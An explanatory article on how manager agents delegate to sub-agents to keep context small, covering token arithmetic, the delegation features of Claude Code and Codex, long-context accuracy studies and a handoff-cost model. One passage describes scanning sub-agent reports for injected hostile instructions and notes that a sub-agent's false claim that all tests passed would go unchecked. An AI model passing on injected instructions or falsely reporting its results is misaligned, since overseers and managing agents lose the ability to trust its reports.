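# Managers and sub-agents in LLM systems: how delegation keeps context small, and what it risks

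## How an agent's context fills and what a sub-agent changes

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of their work as agents. An agent is an LLM that calls tools in a loop. It runs a search, opens a file or executes a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Many agents also pass parts of a job to other agents. The manager is the top-level agent, which holds the user's goal and assigns the work. Developers also call it the main agent, lead agent or orchestrator. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for one subtask.

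The usual argument for delegating to sub-agents is that it keeps the manager's context small. The context is all the text a model has in front of it when it produces its next output, and the context window is the most it can hold. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an introduction to the feature in its programming agent Codex, warns that a session can become less reliable as test logs, stack traces and command output pile up in the main conversation. It recommends moving the work that produces this output to sub-agents, which return summaries.

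### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the programming agent Claude Code, gives the example of fixing the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it opens the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it writes a one-line answer and calls no tool, which ends the loop.

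At each turn, the harness (the software around the model) adds the model's output and the tool's result to the end of the context. The model then processes the whole context again. Nothing is removed between turns, so the three original error messages are still there after the fix. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern to ReAct, a 2023 framework in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation.

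Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write the loop in three lines. Let cₜ be the context at turn t and π the language model. From the context, the model produces a text response rₜ, a choice of tool kₜ and the arguments xₜ for that tool:

(rₜ, kₜ, xₜ) = π(cₜ)

The harness, E, runs the tool and obtains an output oₜ:

oₜ = E(kₜ, xₜ)

It then appends all four items to the context, where ⊕ means "append":

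cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ (rₜ, kₜ, xₜ, oₜ)

Under this rule the context can only grow. Its growth rate depends mostly on the size of oₜ, since one large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens in a single turn.

Long tasks therefore tend to fill the context window, and the common response is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older history with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Claude Code does this automatically, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. Zhu and colleagues point out that such errors are silent and that later reasoning builds on them, with no way to recover once the original text is gone. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system that avoids this loss by storing every message word for word. It attaches identifiers to each summary so that an agent can look up the original,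 although it cannot guarantee that the agent will. Delegation keeps most of the material out of the agent's context from the start, instead of summarising it later.

### A sub-agent as a tool call

For the manager, starting a sub-agent is one more tool call. The arguments xₜ are now a brief, the instructions the manager writes for the subtask. The harness opens a second context containing the brief and the sub-agent's own standing instructions, m, but none of the manager's history. The sub-agent runs its own loop there for as many turns as it takes. Its last message, the report, goes back to the manager as the output of the tool call. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, with a prime for whatever belongs to the sub-agent and n for its last turn:

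π′(·) = π(m ⊕ ·), c′₀ = xₜ

oₜ = r′ₙ

The sub-agent is the same language model with the instructions m placed before everything it reads, though a different model would also work. Its task context starts with only the brief. The manager receives only the sub-agent's final response, so the manager's context grows by the brief, that response and the few words around the call, however many files the sub-agent opened.

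That paper compares a sub-agent with an agent skill, a package of written instructions that an agent loads into its own context and follows. With a skill, the tool's output is m, and every later step of the work is added to the main context. Both designs can use the same package, so the place where the work happens can change while the instructions stay fixed.

Delegation involves two handoffs, in which work passes between contexts as a written message. The manager sends the sub-agent a brief, and the sub-agent sends back a report. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a fixed format for briefs, which covers the task, any input information, the relevant know-how and the location of supporting files. The sub-agent must put its result in its final message or, if the result is a file, give the exact path. They also attach "input-output contracts" to each skill. For example, one skill expects the path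 of a security scanner's report and a severity filter, and returns a list of records with eight named fields. In their experiments, sub-agents beat skills only when the packages had such contracts and step-by-step procedures.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager must check 20 documents of 10,000 tokens each (all numbers here are invented). Every agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, which for the manager include the user's request. A brief takes 300 tokens, and the finding on each document takes 500, whether an agent notes it for itself or sends it as a report. The count excludes the final answer to the user and the short calls that open documents.

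If one agent reads all 20 documents, its context grows to 2,000 + 20 × (10,000 + 500) = 212,000 tokens. If a manager assigns each document to a separate sub-agent, the manager's context grows to 2,000 + 20 × (300 + 500) = 18,000 tokens, and each sub-agent's to 2,000 + 300 + 10,000 + 500 = 12,800 tokens.

| Tokens | One agent | Manager with 20 sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level agent's context at the end | 212,000 | 18,000 |
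| Each sub-agent's context at the end | – | 12,800 |
| Peak context | 212,000 | 18,000 |
| Total over all contexts | 212,000 | 274,000 |

Peak context is the largest context that any single agent in the system has to read. Here it falls by a factor of almost twelve, while the total rises by 29 per cent. The extra 62,000 tokens are 20 more sets of instructions, the briefs (counted once when the manager writes them and again when a sub-agent reads them) and a second copy of every report. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe the same trade-off between a lower peak and a higher total. They argue that the peak affects the quality of reasoning because a model can carry only a limited amount of information across a long input.

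The total in the table counts each piece of text once per context. The bill may not match that total, because the model processes its whole context again at each turn. An agent that opens the 20 documents one at a time processes about 2.24 million tokens of input over 21 turns. The manager and its sub-agents process about 312,000 if the manager sends out all the briefs together, but a single agent that opens all 20 documents at once processes only 204,000. Whether delegation costs more therefore depends on how many turns the single agent would have taken, as well as on the briefs. Providers also store the unchanged opening of a context and charge less when the model reads it again.

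Report length affects the manager's context more than document length does. With reports of 5,000 tokens, its context would reach 108,000 tokens, about half of the single agent's 212,000 instead of about a twelfth. Anthropic similarly warns users that many sub-agents returning detailed results can fill the main conversation. Ehrlich and Blackman keep even the reports out of the manager's context. In their system, one tool call applies the same prompt to every item in a list, with a sub-agent for each item if necessary, and writes the results to a file. The manager can then write a script to combine them. In the example, the manager's context would stay near its starting size, and the largest context would be a sub-agent's, at 12,800 tokens. However, the manager would read none of the findings unless it opened the file.

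### Four reasons for delegating

Developers recommend sub-agents for several reasons, and each needs its own evidence. The reason discussed so far is that sub-agents keep the manager's context small. Anthropic already listed this benefit first in its August 2025 Claude Code documentation.

According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, independent subtasks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. This would save time even if context length had no effect on accuracy.

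A sub-agent can have instructions and tools suited to its job. One that handles database migrations can have rules that would clutter the manager's context, and a reviewer with read-only tools cannot alter the files it reviews. A single agent could load the same rules, though, so a fair test of small contexts has to use the same instructions for the single agent and the sub-agents.

Independent checking differs most from the other reasons for using a sub-agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh sub-agent as a reviewer because it does not inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the code. The benefit comes from what the reviewer has not read, so a reviewer with a long context of its own could be just as independent. The independence is limited when both agents run on the same model, since a fresh context does not prevent mistakes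 the model tends to make from any starting point.

When a manager with sub-agents scores higher than a single agent, the small context may be the cause, but so may better instructions, a second look at the work, or more computation.

### How Claude Code and Codex start sub-agents

The idea of handing a subtask to a separate procedure is older than language models. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh defined "options" in reinforcement learning, each with conditions for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. HuggingGPT (2023) used one language model to direct other models as tools. Claude Code had sub-agents by August 2025, and they became generally available in Codex in March 2026. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, the programmer Willison found the Codex version very similar to Claude Code's.

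In Claude Code, the model chooses when to delegate by matching the task against a short description of each available sub-agent, unless the user names one. According to Anthropic, the sub-agent's new context normally contains its own system prompt, the brief, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It doesn't include the conversation or the files the manager has read, so the brief must include any file path, error message or earlier decision that matters. The manager receives only the sub-agent's final message, but it can resume most sub-agents later with their full history and ask for more. By default, up to 20 sub-agents can run at once, and they can start sub-agents of their own to a depth of three tiers below the main conversation.

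Claude Code can also start a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the entire conversation. A fork keeps its own tool calls out of the manager's context, but its own context starts out as long as the conversation it inherits. If the conversation in the example were 100,000 tokens long when the checking began, an ordinary sub-agent would still finish with 12,800 tokens in its context, while a fork would finish with about 111,000. Evidence about sub-agents that start with a fresh context therefore does not apply to forks.

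Codex was more restrictive in the documentation of June 2026. OpenAI's set-up guide, *Subagents*, states that Codex starts sub-agents only on explicit request and, by default, allows six open threads at once and a single tier below the main session. It advises against deeper nesting because repeated delegation increases token use and delay. The rule about explicit requests may have changed since. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the release of 22 June 2026 added three delegation modes and a token budget for all the agents in a run, which is aborted when the budget runs out. A Codex sub-agent can begin with all of its parent's history, the most recent turns or none, and *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends none for specialists. OpenAI also offers delegation to outside developers as a beta feature for models including GPT-6.2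 Astra, and lists focused context and parallel execution among its benefits.

### The argument in four premises

The case for delegation as a way to keep the manager's context small rests on four premises.

1. Long contexts impair work. A model uses each item in its context less well as more material accumulates, an effect known as context dilution.
2. The manager does not need the detail. It can make its later decisions without the raw material that the sub-agents read.
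3. Reports carry what the manager does need. This assumes that the brief told the sub-agent enough to recognise it.
4. Reports can be trusted. What they state about the work is true, or the manager can tell when it is not.

If all four premises hold, a manager with sub-agents should do better than one agent on tasks long enough that dilution does more harm than the handoffs. The first premise is a claim about models, and experiments can test it without sub-agents.

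Whether the manager can do without the text of the 20 documents depends on the task. If they are separate invoices, it probably can. If they are witness statements, the important fact may be a contradiction between a footnote in one and a date in another, and no sub-agent has read both. Anthropic's own advice doesn't quite settle when to delegate. Anthropic tells users to stay in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share significant context, but it also recommends a chain of sub-agents for designing, implementing and testing, provided that the handoffs are clear.

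The third premise can fail even when the second holds. A 500-token report keeps at most a twentieth of a 10,000-token document, and the sub-agent must choose what to keep without seeing the other 19 reports. The manager can specify in the brief what to look for, but it cannot include something it has no reason to expect.

Claude Code scans each sub-agent's report before the manager reads it, because the sub-agent may have picked up hostile instructions from a web page or a file. The scan flags text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, but Anthropic notes that it does not determine whether the content is malicious. The scan also does not check the report against the work, so a false claim that all the tests passed would reach the manager unchanged.

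## Experiments on accuracy as the context fills

Researchers test whether a long context makes a model perform worse by keeping a question fixed, changing the amount or kind of text around it, and counting the wrong answers. Most of these experiments derive from the 2023 "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one planted sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack).

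Accuracy can decline in such a test for several reasons. The needed fact may be in a part of the context that the model uses poorly, or the model may confuse it with similar but wrong material. A long input may also lower accuracy even when the model has found the fact. An agent's context also contains its own earlier mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely. Some of these problems have simpler remedies than a sub-agent.

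### Position and distracting material

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on answering a question from a set of documents and looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs. The models often did best when the relevant item was at the beginning or end of the input, and much worse when it was in the middle. Later tests did not always find this pattern. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end, and often did better with items in the middle than at the start. *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software, placed the relevant item at 11 different positions and found no notable difference between them. An agent's context usually has the user's request at the start and the latest tool output at the end, so a weakness at the start would matter more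 than one in the middle.

The early needle tests were easy because the question and the needle shared words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to connect the museum with Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short inputs. Chroma similarly found that the less a question resembled its needle, the faster accuracy fell with length.

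Chroma also planted distractors, sentences on the needle's topic that do not answer the question. For example, the needle gave the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. *UNREAL* (2026) compared passages retrieved by a search for the question with the same number of random passages. The retrieved passages lowered accuracy more, and the gap widened as the amount of text increased. An agent that has been searching for something fills its context with text that is on topic but does not answer its question.

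In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, and then asked the same questions with only the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens each. Every model family did better with the extracts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when uncertain with the full histories. The test scored these non-answers as failures, although they would do less harm in an agent's work than confident wrong answers.

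### Length when the model has found the fact

These tests all require the model to find something, so a wrong answer may only mean that the search failed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the search easy by putting all the evidence for a short problem in one block at the start, followed by filler and then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on the same problems dropped by 24.2 per cent.

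They then replaced the essays with blank space, and the two small open models they tested still lost accuracy on every task. Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell 7 points from 87.8 per cent. On simple sums, it made no errors at any length. In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the small models could not attend to it. The only difference from the short problem was then the distance between the evidence and the question, but Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97 to 47 per cent.

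Du and colleagues also tested a remedy much like delegation. One call reads the long input and copies out the relevant evidence, and a fresh call solves the problem from that copy alone. On the mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to about 4 points on a harder test in which the evidence was spread among many documents. The remedy lowered the small open models' scores on that test because they failed to copy out the right evidence.

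### Attention dilution as an explanation

The common explanation for context dilution is that a model spreads its attention too thinly. In a transformer, the design behind most LLMs, each new token draws on the earlier ones through attention. The model gives every earlier token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose one token carries the needed fact and scores 10 higher than each of n other tokens. Its weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), which is 96 per cent with 1,000 other tokens, 18 per cent with 100,000 and 2 per cent with a million. The weight stays steady only if the gap between the scores grows with the logarithm of n.

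This arithmetic is certain, but it does not determine how many mistakes a model makes. A model repeats the calculation in many parallel "heads" and layers, and training can widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Position can also affect attention. *Found in the Middle* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end of its input, whatever their order.

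It is less certain that thinly spread attention causes wrong answers. In Du and colleagues' masked experiment, accuracy fell even though the filler could take no attention away from the evidence. They suspect that training leaves models with a bias against unfamiliar positions. Distance between the evidence and the question cannot be the whole cause either, because Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent when the researchers put the blank space before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question.

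*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests a change to how a model encodes position. On the Helsinki type of question, the change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent at 32,000. Position encoding is therefore part of the problem, at least in small models. The score still fell by about half between the two lengths, with or without the change. Chroma does not explain the mechanism behind its results.

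### An agent's own errors

Small changes in accuracy matter to an agent because it takes many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula behind these figures, then shows that its assumption of constant accuracy fails. The experiment gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on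 the first turn, but Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When those answers were all correct, any decline by turn 100 had to come from length. When some were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it fell more as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning, which means that the model continues the pattern in its context, including a pattern of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but a history of errors still lowered their accuracy.

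Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Current frontier models generally reason before answering too, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense may now be rare. But a working agent often has to build on its earlier results, and then a wrong result does harm whether or not the model imitates its earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, although they note that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such runs were correct.

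A fresh context removes old errors along with everything else. It does not help if the brief repeats one of them as a fact.

### Frontier models in 2026

Retrieval from very long inputs improved rapidly during 2026. One test gives the model a long conversation containing many similar requests, such as requests for poems on the same subject, and asks it to reproduce the response to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of scores from March, lists results for the version with eight similar requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Later in the year, Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent in that range and 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

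Long sessions can still outgrow the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new Codex setup that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so it relies less on compaction.

Models have had more trouble combining many items than finding one. In the OOLONG benchmark, a model answers questions about a whole document made up of many small classification tasks. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy begins to decline once the document exceeds about 40,000 tokens, or 4 per cent of its million-token window. Longer documents also contain more items to track, so the task becomes harder as the length increases. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) has the same problem, because it tests models on chains of logical rules and the longer chains came with longer inputs. GPT-5.5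 stayed accurate up to 16 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to guessing at 22.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) separate the effect of task difficulty from that of length by keeping the synthetic inputs at about 128,000 tokens and changing the task. In one basic version, the model must find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a long list of random strings. A harder version adds eight sequences that are each in order except for one swapped pair. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that can find a sentence in 128,000 tokens may therefore still fail to check every part of them. The results do not measure how much length contributes, because the harder tasks have no short version for comparison.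 An agent with a code tool could solve these tasks exactly with a short program.

General scores on long inputs have the same limitation. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) cites 88.7 per cent for Kimi K3 and 85.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, but the models might also score below 100 per cent on short documents.

There is little evidence from agents handling real tool output. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents that run a chemistry simulator and answer questions about the results. On the 37 questions with the longest outputs, the experimenters raised the limit on how much output went directly into the context. The average input more than doubled for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 and rose by three quarters for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each answered two fewer questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered three more, but differences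 that small could be due to chance. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* cites a 2025 finding by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on long tasks, that failures were unrelated to how full the context window was.

For the best models, the case for a small context now depends on tasks that combine many items or follow many steps, not on finding a fact. The published declines in accuracy on such tasks are for models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the experiments don't separate the effect of a longer context from that of a harder task.

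### A padded-context pilot

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, ran a small experiment that kept difficulty constant and counted two kinds of failure separately. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters, 100 arithmetic word problems with six operations each, using its low reasoning setting. At the top of the context, they instructed the model to finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the number. Between that instruction and the problem, they inserted ordinary prose without digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. They ran each problem twice at each of five context lengths, for 1,000 calls in all.

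| Context (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

Arithmetic accuracy did not measurably decline, though the data are consistent with a change of up to about four percentage points in either direction over the whole range. But at the longest setting, the model left out the answer line in 51 of 200 responses. A program that reads only that line would have rejected all 51, although 47 of them gave the correct number.

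Anchan and Sen conclude that the model's reasoning held up while it followed a distant instruction less reliably. The results fit that conclusion, but they cannot separate the effect of distance from that of context length, because the instruction was always at the top and so moved further from the problem as the context grew. Repeating the instruction next to the problem would help separate the two effects. Anchan and Sen predict that this would remove much of the decline, but they did not test it. The pilot also covers only one small model and one kind of problem.

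If the explanation is right, it matters for managers because their most important instructions usually come at the start of the context. A user may begin by asking for a change that leaves a public interface untouched, and a hundred tool calls later the agent may write code that works but alters the interface. Delegation would keep the instruction close to the work if the manager copied it into the brief. Repeating the instruction every few turns might achieve the same with less overhead.

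The padding in the pilot was prose that had no bearing on the problems and contained no numbers that the model could confuse with theirs. An agent's real history contains near misses, outdated versions of files and its own mistakes, all of which could make accuracy decline more steeply. When Anchan and Sen gave the same model a bookkeeping task in which later steps depended on earlier ones, its failure rate rose far more steeply with length. Padding can also exaggerate the benefit of a fresh context, because removing it loses nothing useful. An agent that starts afresh loses useful history, including the reasons for earlier decisions and the results of failed attempts.

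## Theory of when a fresh context is worth a handoff

The main theoretical argument against handoffs is that a written message can lose information about a task but cannot add any. This is correct for an ideal reader, but real models use long contexts imperfectly, so the benefit of a fresh context may still outweigh the information lost in the handoff.

### The case for a single agent

Let Y be the correct answer to a task, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that pass between agents when several of them divide the work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that the agents compute M from C. M can therefore reveal something about Y only if C already contains it. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, puts this as

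I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which measures how much a reader's uncertainty about Y falls on learning C.

The same ordering holds for error rates. Suppose the best rule for answering from M is right 80 per cent of the time. A reader of C can generate M from C and apply that rule, so it can be right at least 80 per cent of the time, and it may do better by using the rest of C.

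*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example of evidence that is useful only in combination. The evidence is three random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. All three bits together determine the answer, but any two reveal nothing about it. If three sub-agents each read one bit and report only what is informative about the answer on its own, none of them will report anything.

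The argument for a single agent assumes that it extracts every relevant fact from its context, however long, and that no other agent has information it lacks. If a sub-agent runs a search, for example, the results must count as part of C. Tran and Kiela add that both systems must have the same thinking budget, the number of tokens they may spend on intermediate reasoning. The inequality does not include a budget, because an ideal reader needs none. But a real model often answers better from the same text when it thinks for longer, so an unequal budget would confound the comparison.

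Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a decision-theoretic version, in which no network of agents can have a lower expected loss than one ideal decision-maker with the same evidence, whatever the penalty for each kind of mistake. Under a logarithmic score, replacing information H with a message M raises the lowest achievable expected loss by exactly I(Y; H | M), the information about the answer that H contains and M lacks. In the three-bit example, reports that omit one bit lose the whole answer. A checker that only rereads M cannot recover the missing information, but one that runs a test can reduce the loss, because the test result is new evidence.

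Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove a similar result in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* and conclude that hierarchies are necessary only when some constraint prevents bringing everything together in one place. In their theory, the main constraint is the context window.

### Why the guarantee fails for real models

A model can also fall short of the ideal long before its window is full. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with C̃, the degraded version that the agent effectively uses. I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) still holds, but I(Y; C̃) ≥ I(Y; M) is not guaranteed. Sub-agents that each read a short part of C well may pass on more than a single agent extracts from the whole. When Tran and Kiela masked or replaced most of the context in their experiments, a sequence of agents overtook the single agent.

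Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader can compute. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest average log-loss that any of those rules achieves when predicting Y from X. The usable information in X is the improvement over predicting Y without X:

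I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the two versions contain the same information, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a 500-token report contains nothing beyond what was in the 10,000-token document, yet a model may answer better from the report.

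*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) treats attention inside the model as a channel of limited capacity and proves that some problems exceed it, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models tested failed on fairly small problems of this kind. The paper also proves that working step by step can bring any such problem within the channel's capacity. But a single agent can write out its steps too, so this result does not by itself favour sub-agents.

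Theorems about information therefore don't determine which real system will perform better. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a model with limited computing power can improve by doing more work on the same evidence, and passing messages is one way to do that work. Predicting which system will perform better requires measuring how much a long context and a handoff each harm performance.

### Attention tax and handoff tax

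Anchan and Sen combine the two measures in a simple model of a task with L steps, each a single call to an LLM. A single agent starts with a task statement of c₀ tokens and adds k tokens at every step, so its context at step t is c₀ + kt. In the alternative, each agent in a chain takes one or more steps and then writes a note of s tokens, and the next agent starts from the task statement and that note.

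Let ε(c) be the probability that a step fails when the context holds c tokens. The model works with the log-loss of a step,

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

where the logarithm is natural. For small failure rates the two numbers are almost equal, so a 2 per cent failure rate gives a log-loss of 0.0202. If steps fail independently and the task needs every step to succeed, the log-losses add up to a total G, and the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

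Take successors that handle one step each. Every agent after the first has c₀ + s + k tokens in its context. The attention tax at step t is the extra log-loss of the single agent compared with such a fresh agent:

aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The handoff tax h is the harm caused by working from a note instead of the full history, leaving out the benefit of the shorter context. Suppose a step has a log-loss of 0.05 when an agent continues from its full history and 0.03 when a fresh agent starts from a note. If the shorter context alone should have reduced the log-loss to 0.01, the handoff tax is 0.02, even though the handoff lowered the log-loss overall. Measuring the tax requires running the same steps both ways and separately measuring how failure rises with context length.

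Over L steps, the successors avoid the attention tax at every step after the first and pay for L − 1 handoffs. Their advantage is

D(L) = (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L) − (L − 1)h

Each further step changes the one-step successors' advantage by that step's attention tax minus h. The model assumes that a longer context never makes a step more reliable, so the attention tax never falls as the task goes on. If the tax eventually exceeds h, the successors always do better beyond a single crossover length. Otherwise, they never do better.

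If the failure rate does not depend on context length, a fresh context has no benefit, and every handoff with h above zero makes things worse. A single agent is at least as good at every task length, however many steps each successor takes. This matches the conclusion of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues, whose ideal reader does not get worse as its context grows. Anchan and Sen argue that theorists reached opposite conclusions about delegation partly because they assumed different curves for g(c).

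A curve that rises and then levels off can still justify a handoff, because an agent that takes several steps incurs the handoff tax h only once but saves on each step. In one of the paper's examples, the tax is 0.204 and a one-step agent saves at most 0.163, so handing off to one is never worthwhile. A two-step agent saves up to 0.310, and handing off to two-step agents is worthwhile on every task of 28 steps or more.

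### A worked ledger

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note has 300. They chose a plausible straight line for the log-loss, not a measured one:

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

A fresh agent then fails on about 1 per cent of transactions. The single agent's failure rate reaches 5 per cent at the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent at the 100th.

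For a straight line with slope λ, the attention tax is λ(k(t − 1) − s), and adding it up gives

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The successors do better when L exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk). With h = 0.02, this threshold is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so they start to do better at 22 transactions. With h = 0.05, they start to do better at 52.

The attention tax exceeds 0.02 from the 12th transaction, but the crossover doesn't come until the 22nd because the successors first have to make up for ten earlier handoffs that did more harm than good. The table gives the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly under the same assumptions.

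| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction, h = 0.02 | New agent every transaction, h = 0.05 | New agent every five transactions, h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 57.5% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 27.8% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 5.1% | 40.8% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

With the higher handoff tax, the successors do better only after both designs' success rates have fallen below 5 per cent, when neither is much use.

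In this model, the harm from a long context depends on how many steps it affects as well as on its peak size. Suppose an agent has to open a 40,000-token file during a 50-step task. Opening it at the first step adds 0.2 to the log-loss of each step, or 10 in total. Opening it at the last step adds only 0.2, although the peak is the same. Delegation would therefore help most with bulky reading early in a long task.

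### How often to hand off

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful in the ledger. Over a long task, successors that take m steps each pay h/m per step for handoffs, and about λkm/2 per step for the context that builds up between them. The sum is lowest when

m = √(2h/(λk))

For the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 transactions per agent. With h = 0.05 it is about 7. As the last column of the table shows, changing agents every five transactions raises the success rate on a 50-transaction ledger from 22 to 41 per cent. It also moves the crossover from 22 transactions to 8.

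The rule treats h as the same for every m, although a note for twenty steps probably needs to contain more information than a note for two. Writing the note may also take thinking tokens away from the agent's steps. Anchan and Sen include that loss in h, which makes longer assignments more attractive.

The square-root result also assumes that failure rises linearly with context length. If failure instead stays constant up to some length and then rises, a handoff before that length has no benefit, and each agent should take as many steps as fit below it. Anchan and Sen fitted such a curve to their padded-context pilot, counting a missing answer line as a failure. The curve bends at about 27,000 tokens, but this estimate is imprecise. With steps that add 400 tokens, one-step successors would do better from 103 steps if h = 0.02 and from 131 if h = 0.05. With steps that add 2,000 tokens, as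 an agent with long tool outputs might take, they would do better from 20 and 26 steps. When only wrong numbers count as failures, the pilot showed no measurable rise, so it gives no reason to hand off at any length it covered.

### How long a note should be

A longer note preserves more of the history but takes up space in the next agent's context. Writing h(s) for the handoff tax with a note of s tokens, Anchan and Sen show that the best length for one-step successors satisfies

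−h′(s) = λ

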